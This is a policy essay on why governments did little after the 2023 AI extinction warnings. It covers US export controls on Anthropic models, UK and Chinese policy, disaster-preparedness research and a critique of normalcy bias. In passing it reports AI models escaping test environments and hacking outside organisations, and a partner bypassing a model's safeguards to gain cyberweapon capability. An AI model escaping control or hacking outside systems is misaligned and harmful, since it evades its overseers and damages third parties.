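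The order is about hacking and does not mention loss of control or extinction. A model qualifies for early access if its "advanced cyber capabilities" exceed a threshold based on classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models do. The order also rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A Just Security analysis points out that the order could not have created such a requirement anyway without support from an existing or new law.

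Ten days later, the government used a different law to take two models off the market. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of work with Anthropic, which the commerce secretary said was to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

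The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

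Some observers doubt that safety was the real motive. The administration had argued with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But it treated OpenAI cautiously two weeks later. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it released the model widely only after officials agreed in July.

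Commentators with quite different politics have called the result a licensing system in practice. Conner does so for the Center for American Progress, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could hinder the British institute's tests.

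The legal basis for stopping a model is also uncertain. According to Rozenshtein, export law clearly can apply to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet, and it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises similar doubts, noting that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any particular output as dangerous. The government withdrew the controls before any court settled the question.

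The episode still disproves one explanation for inaction, that governments have no means of stopping a model. When American officials decided that a particular model was a security threat, it went offline the same day. The warnings about extinction have never included a named model and a specific flaw for officials to act on.

### Britain, China and the US-China talks

The starkest warning from a head of government came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon start to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that people might be unable to control the result. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles for the compact: humans stay in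 control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check developers' work, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government had already budgeted another £500 million, but this has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as AI testing. A bill now before Parliament would set tougher cybersecurity rules for essential services but would not regulate the developers of advanced models.

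Burnham's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a law for these companies will have to wait until after an international agreement. Britain has the world's best-known testing institute and a prime minister who says a dangerous tipping point is near, but no law that would let him delay a release. Waiting to act with other countries may be sensible, since a British law alone would not stop work in California, but it is also what we would expect from a government that takes its cue from others.

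Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch, mainly to control political content. In November 2026, the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. The government has not yet published a draft, so it is unclear whether the law will deal with loss of control.

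After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported that month. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said AI should stay "always under human control". The incident channel could become useful, but the rest is still a statement of concern.

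### How much came from the extinction warnings?

The evidence of a response to the 2023 warnings is strongest for the Bletchley summit, the British institute and SB 1047, because the people behind them cited the warnings or helped to issue them. SB 53 belongs in the same group as the successor to SB 1047, and so does the RAISE Act, which began with the same aim of preventing mass-casualty harm.

The warnings had less influence on the EU's rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT's success had already led lawmakers to start extending it to general-purpose models by May 2023. But they settled the duties for systemic risk later that year, after Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read out the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. The warnings probably helped those duties survive, even if they did not create them. Biden's order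 is also a mixed case, since it covered national security, discrimination, jobs and many other issues.

Security concerns drove the American measures of June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the order gave the main roles to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes both the order and the export controls as signs that governments are coming to treat advanced AI as a security matter. A system for blocking dangerous hacking tools could later be used to block a model that might escape human control, but only if officials began testing models for that risk.

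Competition has mostly worked against regulation. It was the stated reason for trying to override state laws and a factor in Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order. Governments have taken separate measures on child safety, such as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which address real harms but not catastrophe. Politicians are more protective of these measures. Trump's December order recommended that any federal law leave state rules on child safety alone, and the FRONTIER Act would also preserve protections for minors. Neither gives the same blanket protection to state laws on catastrophic risk.

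### The verdict for each period

"Little policy follow-through" fairly describes what governments put into effect in 2023 and 2024. They held two summits and opened several institutes. By the end of 2024, the only binding duty in force in the West designed for the most advanced models was Biden's reporting requirement, which Trump was about to revoke. California's governor had vetoed the one bill that would have stopped companies from releasing a model likely to cause mass casualties.

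The summary is unfair to the EU, which had passed its law by mid-2024 and was giving companies time to prepare. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, so a critic who expected new laws within 21 months of the March letter was asking for unusual speed. The slow pace of legislation does not excuse the veto or the revocation, in which politicians rejected or removed measures that already existed.

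The summary is wrong about the law in 2025 and 2026. Companies now have binding duties in Europe and California and will soon have them in New York. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, and the American government has in effect ordered one off the market worldwide. The summary is more accurate about results. The first hacks by escaped AI agents tested both the European and California laws. Four months later, there were calls in California to close a gap in the law, and the Commission had not yet opened a formal case.

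Another way to measure progress is to compare what governments have done with what the March letter requested. Europe has a dedicated AI regulator, and governments have put some public money into safety research. The United States began to track the largest training runs and then stopped. California rejected mandatory audits, and no major government has adopted a special liability law for catastrophic harm from AI. No government has required the pause that the letter called for. Even the order to Anthropic only restricted who could use two finished models, and the company could still train the next one.

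## Do governments usually act before a first disaster?

Governments usually spend far more on recovering from disasters than on preparing for them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found that between 1985 and 2004 the American federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparing for natural disasters, or about $16 on relief for each dollar on preparation. The money was for floods, hurricanes and other dangers that everyone knew to be real, so a government that does little about a danger nobody has yet experienced is behaving normally. The best-known exception is the agreement to protect the ozone layer.

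### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra examined whether voters were to blame for this imbalance. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage for almost all 3,141 US counties. Because some counties always favour one party and the whole country swings in some years, they used a regression that compared each county with itself in other elections and removed the national swing. This let them estimate whether the president's party did better in a county after the government spent more there.

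Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000.

Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals, such as compensation for farmers who had lost crops, but not collective relief, such as clearing debris. People may simply like receiving money, which neither a flood barrier nor an AI safety law provides.

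Neglecting preparation was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so the reduction was worth $49 million, while the extra spending was $6.7 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single term. Because flood defences keep working after that, the researchers also counted savings from later terms, discounting them by about a third per term to allow for wear and for what the money could have earned elsewhere. This brought the total saved per dollar to about $15.

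The $15 figure is only a rough guide. The margin of error on the 0.105% allows anything from about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would save less than the average one if governments already fund the most urgent work first. But even at $3, preparation would be well worth the money.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred relief. Support for prevention held up after people read arguments against it, and was also strong in another survey in 2023. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention because the news covers disasters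 instead. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

Both studies could be right. The surveys explained prevention before asking about it, whereas a voter in 1996 would have had to notice a new flood barrier and work out who had paid for it. Polls on AI show a similar split. When asked, 86% of Americans support independent safety standards, but few rank AI among their main concerns. A politician who acts early on AI probably has the public's agreement, but can't count on votes for it without a lot of publicity.

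### Why officials discount warnings

After a disaster, journalists often discover that somebody predicted it and officials did nothing. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, Bazerman holds leaders responsible for many such failures. He and Michael Watkins define a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. His main example is the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials knew that hijackers had tried to turn an Air France plane into a missile in 1994, and that airport security was lax.

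Bazerman attributes these failures partly to common errors of judgement. For example, people are too optimistic and undervalue the future. They would rather allow a large harm by doing nothing than cause a smaller one by acting, and are reluctant to pay to prevent something they have never experienced. He says organisations and politics also get in the way, and that looking for a single cause is a mistake.

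Predictable surprises are easier to identify afterwards. Before 2001, officials also received warnings about attacks that never came, but people looking back mainly notice the warnings that turned out to be right. AI catastrophe does not clearly fit Bazerman's description either. He allows for uncertainty about a disaster's details, but little about whether a large disaster is coming, and AI experts still disagree about that.

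Meyer, De Franco and Otto are more sympathetic to officials in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, the concluding chapter of *Warning about War* (2019), a study of how three governments and three international organisations handled warnings about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. They found that earlier researchers had counted too many documents as warnings, because most official reports either were not presented as warnings or hid the warning among hedges and routine news. Whether officials believed a warning depended on how hard the situation was to diagnose, the political stakes, who gave the warning, how many other issues competed for attention, and whether the warning contradicted existing policy.

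If the same factors apply to AI, the 2023 statement on extinction had the advantages that it could not be mistaken for routine news and that some of the most respected people in the field had signed it. The other factors were less favourable, because the danger was hard to diagnose, ministers had wars and inflation to deal with, and the warning conflicted with a policy of winning the AI race.

Officials who pass on a warning also risk their reputations. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people hesitated to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. This fear has some basis. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived. Some developed a rare paralysing illness, and the head of the government's disease control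 agency lost his job.

### Pandemics, the ozone layer and the Year 2000 problem

Governments had plenty of warning about a pandemic before 2020. After an alarm over bird flu in 2005, the United States wrote a national pandemic strategy, and Congress voted billions of dollars for vaccines and stockpiles. Much of this effort then lapsed. Federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell by more than a quarter between 2002 and 2019, even before adjusting for inflation, and officials never fully replaced the masks they had handed out during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In 2019, months before COVID-19 arrived, the government rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic and found that it lacked the money and supplies to cope. Britain had plans too, but a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza.

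The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but countries did not agree on worldwide limits until after 1985, when British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica. In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the thinning, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out.

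DuPont, the largest CFC producer, made this easier by dropping its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not profit much by refusing to join.

The Year 2000 problem came from programs that stored only the last two digits of a year and might therefore treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers knew how to fix the error, but finding every instance took enormous effort. Governments and companies checked their systems throughout the late 1990s, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The US Commerce Department put the cost of this work at about $100 billion for the United States alone.

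People still argue about whether all that work was necessary, because some countries that did much less also had few problems. Nobody can observe the disaster that would have happened without preparation, so preparation that succeeds can look like a waste of money. Healy and Malhotra suggest that this might explain why voters do not reward it.

| | Pandemics before 2020 | Ozone layer | Year 2000 problem | AI catastrophe |
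|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A virus, but nobody knew which | One family of chemicals | Two-digit dates | Disputed |
| Remedy | Supplies and staff that need money every year | Substitute chemicals | Corrected software | Limits on development, or safety methods that nobody has proved |
| Date | None | None | 1 January 2000 | None |
| Who had to act | Every government | A few chemical companies and their governments | Every organisation with affected computers | A few AI companies and their governments |
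| Could they protect themselves alone? | Partly | No | Mostly | No |

A fixed date helped with the Year 2000 problem, but governments reached the ozone agreement without one, and before they had complete proof that CFCs were to blame. In both successes, experts could say exactly what needed to change, and the remedy let people keep their computers and refrigerators. The organisations that had to act also had their own reasons to do so. A bank that ignored the date error risked its own accounts, and DuPont could hope to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs.

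AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies build the most powerful models. Governments can therefore find the organisations they would need to regulate, and can use computing power as a rough measure of what they are doing. The ozone negotiators started with a partial cut and deepened it later, which suggests that governments need not wait for a perfect AI law.

The comparison fails because AI companies have no equivalent remedy. DuPont could replace CFCs with a chemical that did much the same job, but nobody has a substitute for advanced AI with the same abilities that is known to be safe. A company that stops developing stronger models gives up the product it hopes to sell, while its rivals continue. Two successes are also too few to prove what makes prevention work.

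AI safety is more like pandemic preparedness. It requires money and restraint every year, and because there is no deadline, a government can always put it off. Unlike AI catastrophes, pandemics have a long history, which suggests that even knowing a disaster has happened before is not enough to sustain funding.

### What politicians stand to gain from acting on AI

American politicians had little electoral reason to make AI a priority in 2026. Only 6% of the congressional staff surveyed by Punchbowl News in April expected AI to be a top issue for voters (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). A Pew survey of 3,554 adults in July suggests that the staff were right, although officials may misjudge what voters want, as Gilens and colleagues argue. Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. The economy came first with 29%, and AI was not among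 the answers that at least 4% gave (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

The same survey asked which party people agreed with on 12 issues. On AI, 51% of adults agreed with neither party, 23% with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. The next highest share agreeing with neither party was 33%, on the budget deficit.

A party with a popular policy on AI might win over people whom neither party has satisfied. But those people may want different things. Some may think that both parties are ignoring a threat to humanity, while others are angry about data centres or don't know what either party proposes. When a New York Times/Siena poll asked in September which party voters trusted more on AI, the Republicans led the Democrats by only 42% to 40% (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Rothschild adds that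 voters struggle to work out what either party would do because both keep shifting their positions.

A cautious politician could easily decide to wait, because the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe would be invisible and the costs would fall on an industry that had just spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. However, a politician who waited could not make up for it after human extinction, the way a president who neglects flood defences can still win votes by sending money after the flood.

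### Did the AI incidents of 2026 work as focusing events?

A focusing event can change these incentives quickly. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents for *After Disaster*, defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that is harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm affects a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

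Some events have changed policy quickly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But it notes that school shootings attract enormous attention and seldom lead to new laws. It also argues that COVID-19 does not fit the definition of a focusing event (a sudden event that draws attention to a problem) well, because it spread gradually, affected the whole world and did not surprise experts. An AI danger that grew worse over several years might not fit the definition well either.

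Birkland has since become more cautious about his own theory. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), he writes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a change already under way, but does not guarantee policy change. Campaigners need to have a proposal ready while people are still alarmed, and their opponents try to slow the process until the discussion turns to costs. How much an event focused attention is therefore clear only afterwards, and Birkland has generally looked for effects over the following two years.

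The AI incidents of 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests, met part of his definition because they were unusual and suggested that worse could follow. But nobody died, there were no pictures like those of oil-covered birds in Alaska, and few people could imagine themselves as victims. Neither OpenAI nor the company its models hacked knew about the breach at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The public learned of it from a company announcement.

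Polls show at most a small change in opinion after the incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but the margin of error was three points, and the August poll was also taken after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The Quinnipiac University Poll allows a better comparison because it was conducted in March, before the incidents, and again in September. The share who expected AI to do them more harm than good barely changed between the two.

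Other polls found widespread unease about AI but don't show when it arose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents gave that answer in an AP-NORC poll published in October. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (Rutgers University, 2026) reports that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Much of that rise could have come before July.

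In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. Those calls came in the same weeks as new extinction warnings from Anthropic researchers, so the polls cannot separate their effect from that of the hacks. Despite this attention, AI did not become a leading concern in Gallup's open question.

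The policy response was also modest, mainly requests for information in Europe and calls to strengthen California's law. The toughest American measure of the year, the order that took two Anthropic models offline, came in June, before the companies disclosed any of these incidents.

By Birkland's standard, it is too early to say the incidents have failed to change policy. Congress took almost 17 months to pass a law in response to the Exxon Valdez spill, and OpenAI disclosed the first hack only in July 2026. DeLeo and colleagues also report that a single event seldom leads to new policy, and that repeated experience of the same problem is more likely to. Further incidents before mid-2028 could therefore have more effect than the first ones, particularly if somebody gets hurt.

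## Does normalcy bias explain the gap?

Normalcy bias may be one reason why most people doubt that AI will cause human extinction. But it is a poor explanation for the quarter of American voters who think extinction is likely but don't rank AI among their top two issues, because those voters have told a pollster that they don't expect life to go on as usual. No identifiable study supports the often repeated claim that about 80% of people show the bias in a disaster.

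### The claim at its strongest

The fullest statement of the claim about AI is *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI. It says that about 80% of people show symptoms of normalcy bias during disasters, for instance by ignoring government warnings or failing to shelter from a tornado, and that this is "currently happening with AI". PauseAI argues that a warning of extinction conflicts with most people's beliefs that technology is easy to control, that somebody competent is in charge, and that they and their children will grow old. People relieve the discomfort, it argues, by finding another explanation for the warning, such as that the scientists belong to a cult or that technology companies pay them to create hype.

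In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, uses research on floods to suggest how such a bias might arise. People often refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. The geographer Robert Kates proposed in 1962 that people don't worry about losses larger than those from floods they have recently lived through. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood does so much damage that the average yearly loss rises. Yudkowsky suggests that people may similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

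He does not use the term "normalcy bias" in that passage, but posts on forums about existential risk have since repeated his point under that name. If he is right, the AI hacks of 2026 might become people's idea of the worst that AI can do, because nobody died in them.

### What disaster research supports

There is good evidence for a modest version of the claim. The National Academies report that people who receive an alert usually first assume they are safe, and come to see themselves as at risk only through milling, the checking and talking that follows a warning. Similarly, *Experiential Factors*, training material from FEMA, the American emergency agency, says that people tend to think disasters happen to others until they get confirmation. PauseAI gives the example of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, where survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving and about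 1,000 people took time to shut down their computers and finish other office tasks.

But people also delay for reasons unrelated to normalcy bias. A father may believe a flood warning and still drive towards the water to fetch his daughter. Families often wait until everyone is together, according to the National Academies, and then need time to pack and fill the car with petrol. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, argues that people in danger typically seek out familiar people and places instead of fleeing, and that separation from loved ones distresses them more than the physical danger does.

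Some people freeze in an emergency, though they may fully understand the danger. *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency* (Leach, 2005) attributes this to the lack of time, which interferes with the part of the attention system that people need for unfamiliar tasks.

Other people prepare little because they have judged the odds correctly. Parker and Handmer point out in *Section summary II current malaise* that a particular disaster is very unlikely to severely affect a particular person in any given year. On their account, people fear disasters but have more immediate problems to think about.

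All these people would look much the same to an observer who measured only how long they delayed. Calling the delay "normalcy bias" only describes it unless a researcher can show that they wrongly expected things to stay normal and delayed for that reason.

The Japanese disaster researcher Katsuya Yamori makes a more radical objection in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (2009). He accepts that the concept has helped to identify over-optimistic decisions, but argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert and that it develops afterwards, when they try to make sense of what happened. For example, a resident may have had several things in mind during a flood alert, including the rain, the neighbours and last year's false alarm, but after the flood "she thought it would be fine" becomes the obvious explanation.

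An experiment that Yudkowsky describes shows how easily this could happen. Researchers gave two groups the facts a city had when it decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, which could cause a flood if it became blocked. In the group that knew only those facts, 76% thought a flood was so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. The other group also learned that a flood had occurred, and 57% of them concluded that it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. A third group learned of the flood but was told to ignore it, which made no difference.

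The 1986 Challenger disaster illustrates the same difficulty. PauseAI cites it as an example of normalcy bias because managers did not want to believe Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had predicted that the shuttle would blow up. Yudkowsky instead uses it to illustrate hindsight, writing that to prevent the explosion, the managers would have had to act on every warning sign that looked as serious as the one that turned out to matter. Whether they were biased depends on how many other such warnings they had, which we can't learn from looking only at the one that came true.

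Despite Yamori's view, Takemoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents’ Awareness*, still call normalcy bias a significant barrier to action against heavy rain in Japan. They add that residents often need some trigger besides official information before they move. People who sensibly check a warning before acting on it would probably need one too.

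### Where the 80% figure comes from

PauseAI quotes a short 2013 Gizmodo article, *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*. Wikipedia cites the same article for the 80% figure. An archived copy of Wikipedia's entry *Normalcy bias* from December 2012 describes how people react to warnings in similar terms, but the opening of its account of the effects doesn't include the percentage.

The surviving text of the Gizmodo article gives a different figure: about 70% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster, while 10–15% panic and 10–15% act appropriately. Subtracting the two smaller groups from 100% leaves 70–80%, which may be where the higher figure came from. The article lists four publications at the end but does not cite any of them for the 70%.

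*The continuity principle* (Omer and Alon, 1994) defines normalcy bias as underestimating how likely a disaster is or how much disruption it will cause. It also describes an "abnormalcy bias", which is underestimating how well victims can cope. Because normalcy bias is defined by what people expect, measuring it would mean comparing their expectations with the real danger.

The 70–80% figure seems to describe people who are stunned when a disaster strikes, rather than normalcy bias. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* attributes almost the same numbers to disaster psychology, stating that 70 to 80% of people are stunned and do not know how to respond when a disaster strikes, and only about 10% immediately do the right thing. The idea may go back to the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst's *Individual reactions to community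 disaster* (1951), but this is a guess, since none of the later sources in this chain documents the link. Tyhurst estimated that most disaster victims were stunned and bewildered, feeling no conscious emotion but showing bodily signs of fear.

Being stunned by a disaster is different from disbelieving a warning. Gizmodo's main example is a group of uninjured passengers who stayed in their seats as flames spread towards them after two planes collided at Tenerife in 1977. The disaster had already begun, and they had about a minute to react. The figure is doubtful even for disasters in progress, since later researchers list the belief that survivors are too dazed to help themselves among the common myths about disasters. The figure can't be used to estimate how many people would ignore a warning about AI that they have had three and a half years to consider.

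### How well the bias fits opinion about AI

Normalcy bias should lead people either to think catastrophe is unlikely or to believe that it will harm other people. The first prediction fits most Americans, since only a minority call extinction from AI likely and far fewer expect it within ten years. But people who had weighed the evidence and found it weak would give the same answers. Many AI researchers, who know the subject well, also put the chance at around 5%.

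Normalcy bias doesn't explain the gap well among the 27% of voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll. If it kept most of them from ranking AI highly, it can't have done so by making them think extinction unlikely. The effect of question wording suggests that some of them may not have meant what they said. If so, their real estimates could be low enough for normalcy bias to apply, but the gap would also be smaller.

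Changes over time are another problem for the theory. Since 2023, American liberals have become much more worried that AI could end humanity, and conservatives have not. A tendency that nearly everyone has would not produce that difference by itself. It would have to interact with something that differs between the two groups, such as which politicians and news sources they trust, and that factor would then explain much of the difference.

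People also seem able to take in the warnings, which raised concern in both the Zurich experiments and the Harvard survey. Both results count against a bias that blocks the message entirely, though they don't rule out one that slows people down.

Polls on jobs give some support to the prediction about harm to others. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. In a Pew survey of more than 5,200 workers the same year, 32% expected AI to reduce their own job opportunities. Quinnipiac later found a similar difference.

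However, these answers can all be correct, since most workers could keep their jobs while many others lost theirs. To detect a bias, a pollster would have to ask a representative sample of workers to estimate, as percentages, both their own chance of losing their job to AI and the average worker's. If their estimates averaged 10% for themselves and 25% for the average worker, they would be too optimistic about themselves compared with everyone else, whatever AI eventually did to jobs.

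### Believing without feeling

Defenders of the theory reply that people can call extinction likely without feeling that the danger is real, much as a smoker can know the statistics on lung cancer without feeling at risk. PauseAI writes that people may "rationally consider" the end of humanity but "will not feel it". The group also points to scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a very large number of deaths than about a smaller one. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 80 million, but hardly anyone reacts to it that way.

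Yudkowsky thinks the prospect of extinction may trigger "a different mode of thinking". He describes people who would never hurt a child but who say, when they hear of a risk to everyone, that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

Some evidence supports this reply. In 2023, more Americans told pollsters they were concerned about extinction from AI than worried about AI day to day. In the tornado study, people's thoughts and fears about tornadoes were a better guide to whether they had protected themselves than their estimates of the risk were. A voter who says extinction is likely but seldom thinks about it may therefore do very little.

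On this account, people already hold the alarming belief, but it has too little emotional force. That differs from normalcy bias, in which people wrongly expect life to go on as normal. The two problems call for different remedies. Better evidence might persuade someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely, but someone who already thinks it likely might need to hear about it from a friend or see a harm that makes it vivid.

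Combining the two theories also makes them hard to disprove. People who call extinction unlikely would be showing the bias, and so would people who call it likely and carry on as before. PauseAI suggests that those who accuse campaigners of being cultists or alarmists may be reacting out of fear and denial, so almost any response except joining the campaign would count as evidence for the theory. But PauseAI acknowledges that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and that people may feel powerless or copy those around them. These points match the other three explanations of the gap.

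Yoshua Bengio said that it was "very hard, in terms of your ego" to accept that his life's work might endanger humanity, and that he had not wanted to think about it too much. This is good evidence of a psychological obstacle in one leading researcher, and he suspects that others had it too. But most voters have no career in AI to protect, so this obstacle would not keep them from facing the danger.

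### Thoughts of death and exponential growth

Trippenbach and colleagues propose two more specific obstacles. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. The paper relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people respond by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch people's attention but soon lead them to dismiss the message. Trippenbach and colleagues think much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it.

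Most of the research they cite is about other behaviour. In the best-known experiment, from 1989, American judges who had just answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, compared with $50 among judges who had not. This suggests that thinking about death makes people enforce their values more harshly, but the judges had no warning to accept or reject. Other studies they cite found that people are reluctant to discuss death, even with relatives during cancer care, and that advertisements that remind people of death make them more resistant to change. In the Many Labs 4 project, published in 2022, 17 laboratories tried and failed to reproduce another of the theory's classic results.

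Even if the theory is right, it does not clearly predict how people will respond to warnings about AI. A reminder of death might lead people who admire new technology to reject the warning, but make people who already distrust technology companies more hostile to them.

Trippenbach and colleagues also give examples of the public paying attention to death. Web searches about AI regulation were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose as the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped make that danger a public issue. They argue that people could picture nuclear war because they had seen images of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. That is plausible, but it implies that unfamiliarity, rather than the thought of death, keeps people from paying attention.

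Trippenbach and colleagues also propose that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every six months. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same absolute increase every six months would predict 11 times the starting level after five years, but the true figure would be 1,024 times. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people make this mistake, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias showed it.

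The laboratory evidence for this bias is therefore better than the evidence for death avoidance, but the bias has a limited effect on opinion about AI. It could make people think that powerful AI is further away than it is, which would help explain why so few expect extinction within ten years. It matters less for people who already call extinction likely, unless they rank AI low because they wrongly believe it is decades away. The bias also concerns how fast AI improves, and someone could predict that perfectly and still expect humans to stay in control.

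Trippenbach and colleagues did not test either proposal on AI warnings. Their message test compared the appeal of different themes and did not measure whether people were avoiding thoughts of death or misjudging growth. A fairly simple experiment could test the second idea directly. Researchers could show all participants the same warning, teach half of them how repeated doubling works, and then ask everyone when they expect dangerous AI and how highly they rank the issue.

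### How to recognise normalcy bias

Whether a catastrophe happens would not show who was biased. If AI never causes one, a person who ignored the evidence and a person who studied it and found it unconvincing will both have been right. They differ in how they reached their belief, so researchers would have to study that now, before hindsight affects people's answers.

One way to test for normalcy bias is to see whether people respond equally to good and bad news. Researchers could ask people to estimate the risk, then show half of them a credible expert's estimate that is 10 percentage points higher than their own and the other half one that is 10 points lower. People who are weighing the evidence should change their estimates by about the same amount in either direction, provided they find the two experts equally credible, while people with normalcy bias should change theirs more when the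 expert's estimate is lower. The Harvard event did not test this, because its main speaker argued that the danger was extreme.

Researchers could also score forecasts about nearer events, such as whether AI will pass a given test or cause a given amount of damage by the end of next year. People who consistently predicted less change than occurred would show a bias towards the status quo. They could still be right about extinction, but their confidence that nothing drastic will happen would deserve less weight.

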